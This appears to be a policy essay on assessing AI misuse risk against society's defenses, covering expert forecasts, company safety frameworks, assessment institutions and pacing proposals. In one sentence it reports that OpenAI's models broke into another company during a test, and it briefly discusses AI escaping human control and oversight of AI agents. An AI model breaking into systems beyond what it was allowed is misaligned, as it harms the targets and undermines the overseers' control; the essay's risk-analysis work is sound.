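SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, tries to connect capability tests to steps in an attack. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Researchers showed security experts increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve and asked, at each level, how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step. For example, one expert raised the estimate for creating malware by 5% after learning that a model could solve one of the tasks.

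The study followed a procedure called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first estimate alone, then compare their reasons, then give a second private estimate. The organizers combine the second estimates. This limits the influence of the most confident participant. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* extends the approach to complete risk models. Analysts can link the steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which events affect the probability of others. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that analysts can later add new evidence about one step to such a network and reduce the uncertainty of the whole model.

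The method produces a probability for each step, which is then used to estimate harm. Its weakest part is the expert's inference from a model's success on a puzzle to its success in a real crime. Experts may agree that a model can solve a hard challenge but disagree about whether real networks resemble it. If two models both solve the hardest task, experts would also give them the same probability, even if one is far better at a complete intrusion. An estimate for today's defenses goes out of date when defenders change them, so the question put to experts should specify the defense as well as the model.

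SaferAI's work is an early attempt to model how capabilities lead to outcomes, and most of this work remains to be done. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, includes such models among its suggested projects. It suggests that researchers first study what currently limits attackers and trace how particular capabilities led to damage in past cases, such as the destructive NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 and the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack of 2021. The experts could then check their probabilities against these cases.

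### Asking experts about an epidemic

Another approach is to ask forecasters for the final probability without estimating the individual steps. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2025 for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They also estimated how that risk would change if AI models reached certain abilities or society adopted certain protections.

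The median expert put the baseline annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models had several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the reported figure fell to about 0.4%. If each risk stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3%, 14% and 4%, respectively.

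On these numbers, safeguards would remove more than nine-tenths of the increase. A net assessment needs results like this, which put a capability and a defense into the same forecast. But the figures are judgments about events with almost no precedent, and few people can reliably tell a 0.3% risk from a 1% one.

The median also hides disagreement. If five experts answered 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%, the median would be 0.3% and the average 4.3%. A government that feared the fifth expert might be right would prepare for a much larger expected loss than the median implies. A conditional forecast can also include risk that the ability itself doesn't cause. If models match top virologists by 2028, laboratory automation may also have improved, which could raise the risk by itself.

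The institute later had the forecasters predict the results of the novice laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and reported their accuracy in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were more accurate than biosecurity or virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They had also seen each other's forecasts, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

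They expected the risk of an outbreak to be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The smaller rise makes sense if much of the risk comes from people who do not need the help. For instance, if a quarter of the baseline risk came from novices and their contribution rose fivefold, the total would double.

### When incidents coincide

Most estimates cover one kind of harm at a time, but the defenses overlap. A cyberattack on hospitals and an outbreak of disease both need emergency managers, nurses and working telephones. Suppose a region has 100 emergency staff. The cyberattack would need 60 of them and cause a loss of $50 million, while the outbreak would need 70 and cause a loss of $80 million. The region can handle either one. If both happen together, it is 30 people short. If *N* is the number of staff, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers needed, and each missing person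 adds a loss of *k*, the joint loss is

$$L_{12} = L_1 + L_2 + k\,\max(0,\; n_1+n_2-N)$$

If each missing person adds $2 million, the joint loss is $190 million, compared with $130 million from adding the separate estimates.

How much this matters depends on how often the incidents coincide. If each happens in 5% of weeks and they are unrelated, they coincide in one week out of 400, and the shortage adds only about 2% to the expected loss. If criminals wait for outbreaks because overwhelmed hospitals are more likely to pay a ransom, and 60% of their attacks coincide with an outbreak, the shortage adds 28%. Separate estimates are most misleading when the incidents have a common cause or an attacker chooses the timing.

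In May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, ransomware forced Ireland's public health service to shut down its computer systems. Failures can also spread between services. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal disrupted mobile phone networks because many base stations had only a few hours of battery power. An emergency plan that relied on calling staff in by mobile phone would have been less reliable during the blackout, when it was most needed.

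Adding separate estimates can also overstate a loss by counting it twice, as when a cyberattack and a power cut would each close the same operating room. Analysts therefore need to trace what each service depends on before they can say whether the combined loss is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate estimates.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a 2025 proposal by Perrier to model the dependence between stages of an AI incident partly with copulas, functions that specify how likely several variables are to take extreme values together. Where data are missing, Perrier would borrow distributions from other fields. The mathematics is well established, but nobody has enough data on simultaneous AI-related disasters to know which copula is right. At this stage, a region would probably learn more from a drill in which hospitals, power companies and phone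 networks respond together.

### Scenarios and war games

Drills and war games are better than formulas at revealing conflicts between plans, such as two agencies counting on the same helicopters. They also let the attacker adapt without a prewritten rule. The National Academies review of the bioterrorism assessment recommended such exercises because a red team trying to win exposes how defenders respond to each move. But games don't yield reliable probabilities, and the players may all overlook the same possibility.

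*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that governments should prepare for a range of futures instead of relying on one forecast. It points out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. It also recommends planning for some attacks even if they are unlikely, and choosing observable triggers for revising the plan, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks.

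The point about actions is a better objection to bare forecasts than to numbers in general, because a model of attack and defense can compare two actions even when the total risk is very uncertain. Suppose nobody knows whether a sector will face 100 or 1,000 attacks next year. If one defense lets 5% through and another at the same price lets 8% through, the first is better in either case, as long as the choice of defense does not affect the number of attacks. Officials can use scenarios to check that condition, then use numbers to compare the defenses.

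### Insurance for disasters that have not happened

Every year, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 2001, gives US insurers a detailed description of an imaginary attack, including its time and place. The insurers calculate what they would have to pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

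The program's exercise involves estimating the size of the loss but not its probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) had earlier described a version that includes both. An agency writes a detailed story of a disaster, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and cost. The underwriters update their estimates as real events occur. The agency combines the results, publishes them with the story, and then starts on the next story.

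The calculation uses a standard insurance model. If a type of disaster occurs an average of *λ* times a year and causes an average loss of *Z*, the expected annual loss is *λZ*. A disaster expected once in 200 years that would cost $20 billion therefore adds $100 million to the expected annual loss.

Carpenter and colleagues are mostly concerned with disasters that nobody has thought of, because these count as zero in any estimate until someone writes a story about them. They want the writers to be independent of the underwriters, and the stories to be detailed enough to show which decision could have prevented the disaster. This detail can also make estimates less pessimistic, since an underwriter may find that a frightening story requires several unlikely events.

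Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely. An attack of a given type may be quite likely somewhere in the country but almost impossible on one named street on one particular morning. Underwriters need to know whether they are pricing the specific attack or the general type, and adding up losses from overlapping scenarios would count the same loss twice. Insurers that sell the coverage could also gain from high estimates.

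Publishing the estimates is a more serious problem for deliberate attacks. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who is unsure what will work and tries whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. A published list of well-researched disasters, with the expected damage for each, could help such an attacker choose. The agency could publish total losses and the state of the defenses while keeping attack details confidential, but outsiders would then find the estimates harder to check.

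The estimates can at least be checked as a group. A single forecast of 1% a year could be wrong for decades without anyone noticing. But if underwriters gave each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance a year, they would expect about one disaster a year. If those estimates were right, five years without any would have a probability of only 0.7%, so such a run would suggest that they were too high. Different underwriters could also estimate the probability of the same scenario, and a tenfold disagreement would show where more research is needed.

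### Nine predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, makes its claims checkable in a different way, by ending with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may occur. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack with cyber, biological or chemical weapons.

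Stephen Casper, one of its authors, defined a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). Some AI laws use similar thresholds. A clear threshold prevents people from arguing afterward about whether the event was big enough. It is harder to settle whether an attack was "AI-enabled", since an attacker might have used a chatbot only to translate a manual. Investigators would have to judge what the attacker could have done without the chatbot, which is the baseline problem again.

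Casper expects the model responsible to be either a leading closed model with poor safeguards or one with open weights. This prediction rules out less than it appears to, because almost any closed model will look poorly safeguarded after a terrorist has used it. It would be easier to prove wrong, and therefore more informative, if it included a test, set in advance, that separates good safeguards from poor ones.

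Predictions about how the first attack will happen also cannot be scored until one occurs, and they give little information about how likely an attack is. Forecasts about the parts of an estimate can be scored much sooner. For example, an assessor could give a probability that, by the end of next year, an open-weight model will take over a cyber range with a security team on duty, or that half of a country's regional hospitals will install urgent fixes within a week. The results would show whether the assessor understands the attackers and the defenders before anyone has to rely on the final estimate.

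## Who could do the assessment, and what it would change

AI developers deciding whether to release a model are the most likely users of such an estimate today. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and identified nine recurring elements, including capability thresholds, protection against theft of model weights, and conditions for halting development. None of the nine is an estimate of how well hospitals, banks or public health agencies could cope with misuse.

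### How far company frameworks count defenses

The table compares four frameworks. Anthropic's is the version of July 2026, and the others date from 2025.

| Company | Baseline | How outside defenses enter | If a rival releases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, for help with new biological or chemical weapons | No required measurement, but a promise of advice to policymakers | It may argue that its own model adds little risk, if its board and an oversight trust approve |
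| OpenAI | The tools of 2021 for biology and chemistry; its own researchers in 2024 for AI that speeds up AI research | Through the target, since "Critical" cyber ability means success against well-protected systems | It may relax its requirements under four conditions |
| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI, for biological and similar weapons | Indirectly, through expected harm | Its use of some safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
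| Meta | What attackers could do without the model | Indirectly, through attack scenarios | A model that only matches a rival's may not count as critical |

Anthropic makes the most specific promise about outside defenses, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic will identify the most worrying threat pathways and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. It does not promise to wait for anyone to act on them. Its risk reports, due every three to six months, estimate the absolute risk that remains after its own safeguards. A careful estimate of that risk would have to account for vaccines and hospital care, but Anthropic doesn't commit to measuring either.

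Google DeepMind's threshold for biological weapons depends on additional expected harm. A vaccine that halves the deaths from an attack also halves its expected harm, so applying this threshold properly requires some estimate of defenses. OpenAI's cyber threshold refers to "well-protected systems", so a model could fall short of it and still do great damage to poorly protected hospitals.

The companies' plans for a rival's release differ more. Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now says it can't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't, because if a careful company paused, the least careful ones might set the pace. If it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it still promises to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is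 contained. If it relies on a marginal-risk argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors.

Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause as soon as it appeared. The check on overall risk is the hardest to carry out without a net assessment, since OpenAI would need to know how much harm the rival's model can already do against existing defenses. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in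 August 2026, so the clause may change.

Meta's critical threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. On a literal reading, a second model with the same dangerous ability would not meet the threshold, even if its release gave that ability to many more people.

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. An appendix lists the offense-defense balance as a possible source of systemic risk, along with the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse a model. But the code's rules on risk tiers, which METR quotes, require companies to define the tiers by what a model can do and let them add estimates of risk if they choose. A company could therefore discuss hospitals' defenses in its analysis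 and still use thresholds that would stay the same if those defenses collapsed.

### Who knows what

A developer knows how often its model succeeds, what a run costs and how hard its safeguards are to bypass, but it usually doesn't know how many hospitals have someone watching their networks at night. A national cyber agency may know this from inspections and incident reports, but it can't test an unreleased model without the developer's help.

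For example, a developer might find that its model takes over 60% of networks that nobody is watching and 10% of those with an alert security team. If a cyber agency knows that 30% of hospitals have such a team, the two can estimate that the model would take over 45% of hospital networks. The developer alone could say only that the figure was between 10% and 60%. They would have to exchange a few percentages, but not the model's weights or the names of the weak hospitals.

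Developers can be reluctant to share the evidence behind a summary. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers can therefore check only part of METR's reasoning.

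OpenAI has also invited METR and three other organizations to work inside the company, where they will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This should produce better evidence about OpenAI's models and controls, but evaluators working at a developer are no better placed than the developer to learn whether a water company has tested its backups.

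### Four possible homes

An assessment needs both kinds of information and somebody with a reason to be honest about the result. Four kinds of organization could lead it:

| Lead organization | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Knows its model and can test it early | Earns money from releasing it |
| AI security institute | Can test several companies' models with government support | Often depends on companies for access |
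| Security agency | Has intelligence and reports of real attacks | Works in secret and may know little about hospitals or courts |
| Independent body | Can criticize companies and the government | May have no power to obtain data from either |

In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues proposed an intermediary between companies and governments. It would work inside and outside the companies, protect their trade secrets and guide the development of countermeasures. They argued that companies lack the classified intelligence needed to study what hostile states might do with AI, while governments at the time lacked the technical teams and computing power.

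Zelikow and colleagues would keep this body separate from regulators. Its evaluators would explain the risks and leave elected governments to weigh them against the benefits. That separation should make companies more willing to share bad news, but it could let a government quietly ignore it. Zelikow and colleagues supported leaving civilian AI institutes in charge, partly because national security rules tend to obstruct cooperation between countries.

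Two parts of the proposal carry risks. Zelikow and colleagues expect evaluators to build models designed to do harm, so that defenders can learn what to look for. They compare this to vaccine researchers having to handle dangerous pathogens. Since the essay appeared, OpenAI's models have broken into another company during a test, so such work requires strict containment. The proposal would also give governments an interest in the profits of the companies they rely on, which could make it harder for the intermediary to recommend delaying a product. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the essay, used to run Google.

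CSIS proposes a more detailed division of labor for the United States. CAISI would coordinate with the government's cybersecurity agency, the defense, energy and health departments, national laboratories and independent experts. Congress would pay for secure cyber ranges, controlled biological facilities and access for evaluators. Agencies that buy leading models would require repeated evaluations, incident reports and audit logs, which would give the government some leverage without a new licensing law.

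The list of agencies is useful because each has information that CAISI lacks. But the tests CSIS recommends would measure uplift, by comparing what novices, experts, organizations and states can do with and without a model. A net assessment would also need figures from the health department, such as how long hospitals take to restore their records, and somebody would have to test those figures in drills.

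An AI security institute seems best placed to lead the assessment, with staff on loan from the agencies that know the defenses and an outside reviewer free to publish disagreements. Britain already has part of this arrangement, since its AI Security Institute (AISI) works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The arrangement's weakness is that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation may not get access to the models that matter most. Anthropic, for example, was able to keep Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing.

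### What a result could change

A finding about defenses can affect when a developer releases a model. Say hospitals need nine months to prepare, and attackers will have an equivalent model five months after the release. If hospitals start on release day, they are exposed for four months. Delaying the release by two months cuts the exposure to two months, but only if hospitals learn what is coming at the start of the delay.

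A rival's release can also cut the benefit short. If *D* is the preparation time, *L* the lag before attackers catch up, *w* the delay and *r* the time until a rival releases an equivalent model, the exposure is

$$E = \max\bigl(0,\; D - L - \min(w, r)\bigr)$$

If a rival is one month behind, a two-month delay reduces the exposure only to three months.

The assessment could also show who should get early access to a model, since the model helps most where finding flaws takes longer than installing fixes. CSIS points to GOLD EAGLE, a US clearinghouse that coordinates the use of AI to find and fix software flaws, and wants similar arrangements for biology and nuclear security.

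An assessment can guide spending by estimating how much a month of exposure costs. If a month costs $30 million and the government can spend $40 million to get hospitals ready two months sooner, the spending avoids $60 million in losses and is worthwhile. Delaying the model's release by a month would avoid $30 million in losses, but everyone who wanted the model for other work would have to wait. Spending on defenses will often be the better choice for ordinary cybercrime. Delay is easier to justify when a single successful attack could kill thousands of people or when no amount of money would prepare the defenders in time.

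### Whether pacing proposals measure defenses

Pacing means controlling how fast AI capabilities advance. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes it as going faster when society is comfortable with its security and resilience, and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm its institutions. By that definition, setting the right pace requires measuring society's defenses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress should slow so that risk prevention can keep up, but he opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation in November with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

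Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh (2026) describes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused general releases of new advanced models to let safety and security measures catch up.

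The wait would help outside defenders only indirectly. If a developer produces a much stronger model every six months and the full wait is added to that time, a new one would arrive every eight or nine months. A hospital that takes 12 months to replace an old computer system would then face about 1.3 to 1.5 new generations of models during the project instead of two. With a 14-day wait, it would face about 1.9. The wait would also be the same length whether hospitals needed two months to prepare or two years, because it does not depend on any measurement of their defenses. Lawmakers could change this by requiring companies to include outside defenses in the risk assessments that Amodei also proposes.

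Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that reducing the risks enough would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Lifland is discussing how long it would take to make superintelligent AI safe, but a slowdown of years would also suit defenders who replace equipment slowly. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had already questioned whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Using outside assessors would partly address that concern.

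Anthropic's December paper deals with how to measure progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. For a text of *N* tokens, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

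Loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but Kaplan considers it incomplete as a basis for limits. It leaves out the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in hacking ability. It also leaves out everything beyond the model and the text, so it would not change if every hospital in a country installed all its missing software updates.

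Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Of these, only the oversight measure covers a defense, and that defense is inside Anthropic. This focus suits the risk of AI improving itself beyond human control, where the developer's own monitoring is the main protection, but it is a poor guide to misuse, which does its harm outside the company. A pacing agreement could cover both risks by adding milestones for outside defenders, such as most regional hospitals having restored their records from a backup in the past year.

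### Objections to using it in decisions

A company could use a favorable assessment as an excuse to release a model. It might argue that hospitals will cope, then leave them to deal with the harm if it is wrong. The developer should not choose the tests, and assessors can make the excuse harder to use by counting only defenses they have tested and by using the low end of the plausible range for each defense's success rate. If a defense stops 19 of 20 test attacks, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 75%, which would let through five times as many attacks as the measured 95% suggests.

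Zelikow and colleagues want agreed standards to create safe harbors, which protect companies that follow the standards from some lawsuits. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Amodei's rule is safer for net assessment, because a company that can still be held liable has less to gain from an optimistic assessment. But companies may share less if plaintiffs can use what they disclose.

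Weak defenses could also become a reason to restrict AI forever, since some hospital will always be behind. Zelikow and colleagues point out that society accepted steam engines, electricity and aircraft despite serious dangers. So an assessor should compare releasing a model with withholding it, rather than require every defense to be strong. A restriction should also have an end date and a task for defenders to finish by then. If the share of prepared hospitals rises from 40% to 70% during a three-month delay, the delay is working. If it rises only to 42%, another three months will probably achieve little without more money or staff. A catastrophic threat might still justify an extension, but the government should then have to explain why it has not fixed the defenses.

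Publishing weaknesses could help attackers choose targets. CSIS recommends disclosing enough about methods and limitations for others to audit an evaluation, but no instructions that would enable misuse. Following that advice, assessors could publish the share of hospitals that failed a drill and give each hospital its own result in private. Too much secrecy is also a problem. For example, outsiders still can't judge most of the work of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Anthropic's rules for external review are a useful model because reviewers see almost the whole risk report and comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. The rules require such a review only in some cases. They would work better if assessors also had to publish older details once defenders had fixed the weaknesses.

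Assessments can also be out of date by the time they are finished. Anthropic's risk reports can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months later, so the latest report could rest on information seven months old. AISI's hardest cyber range went from unsolved to solved in less time than that. Anthropic promises extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the pace may increase further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, based on what it expects from future models. If progress becomes twice as fast, findings about what attackers can do will stay current for roughly half as long.

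Assessors can prepare for new models by writing conditional findings. For example, they could establish in advance that regional hospitals would need emergency help if a freely available model could take over a monitored network in under five hours. Officials could then act the same week a new model met that condition. Assessors would need to revise the threshold only when the hospitals' defenses changed, which they could check through regular drills.
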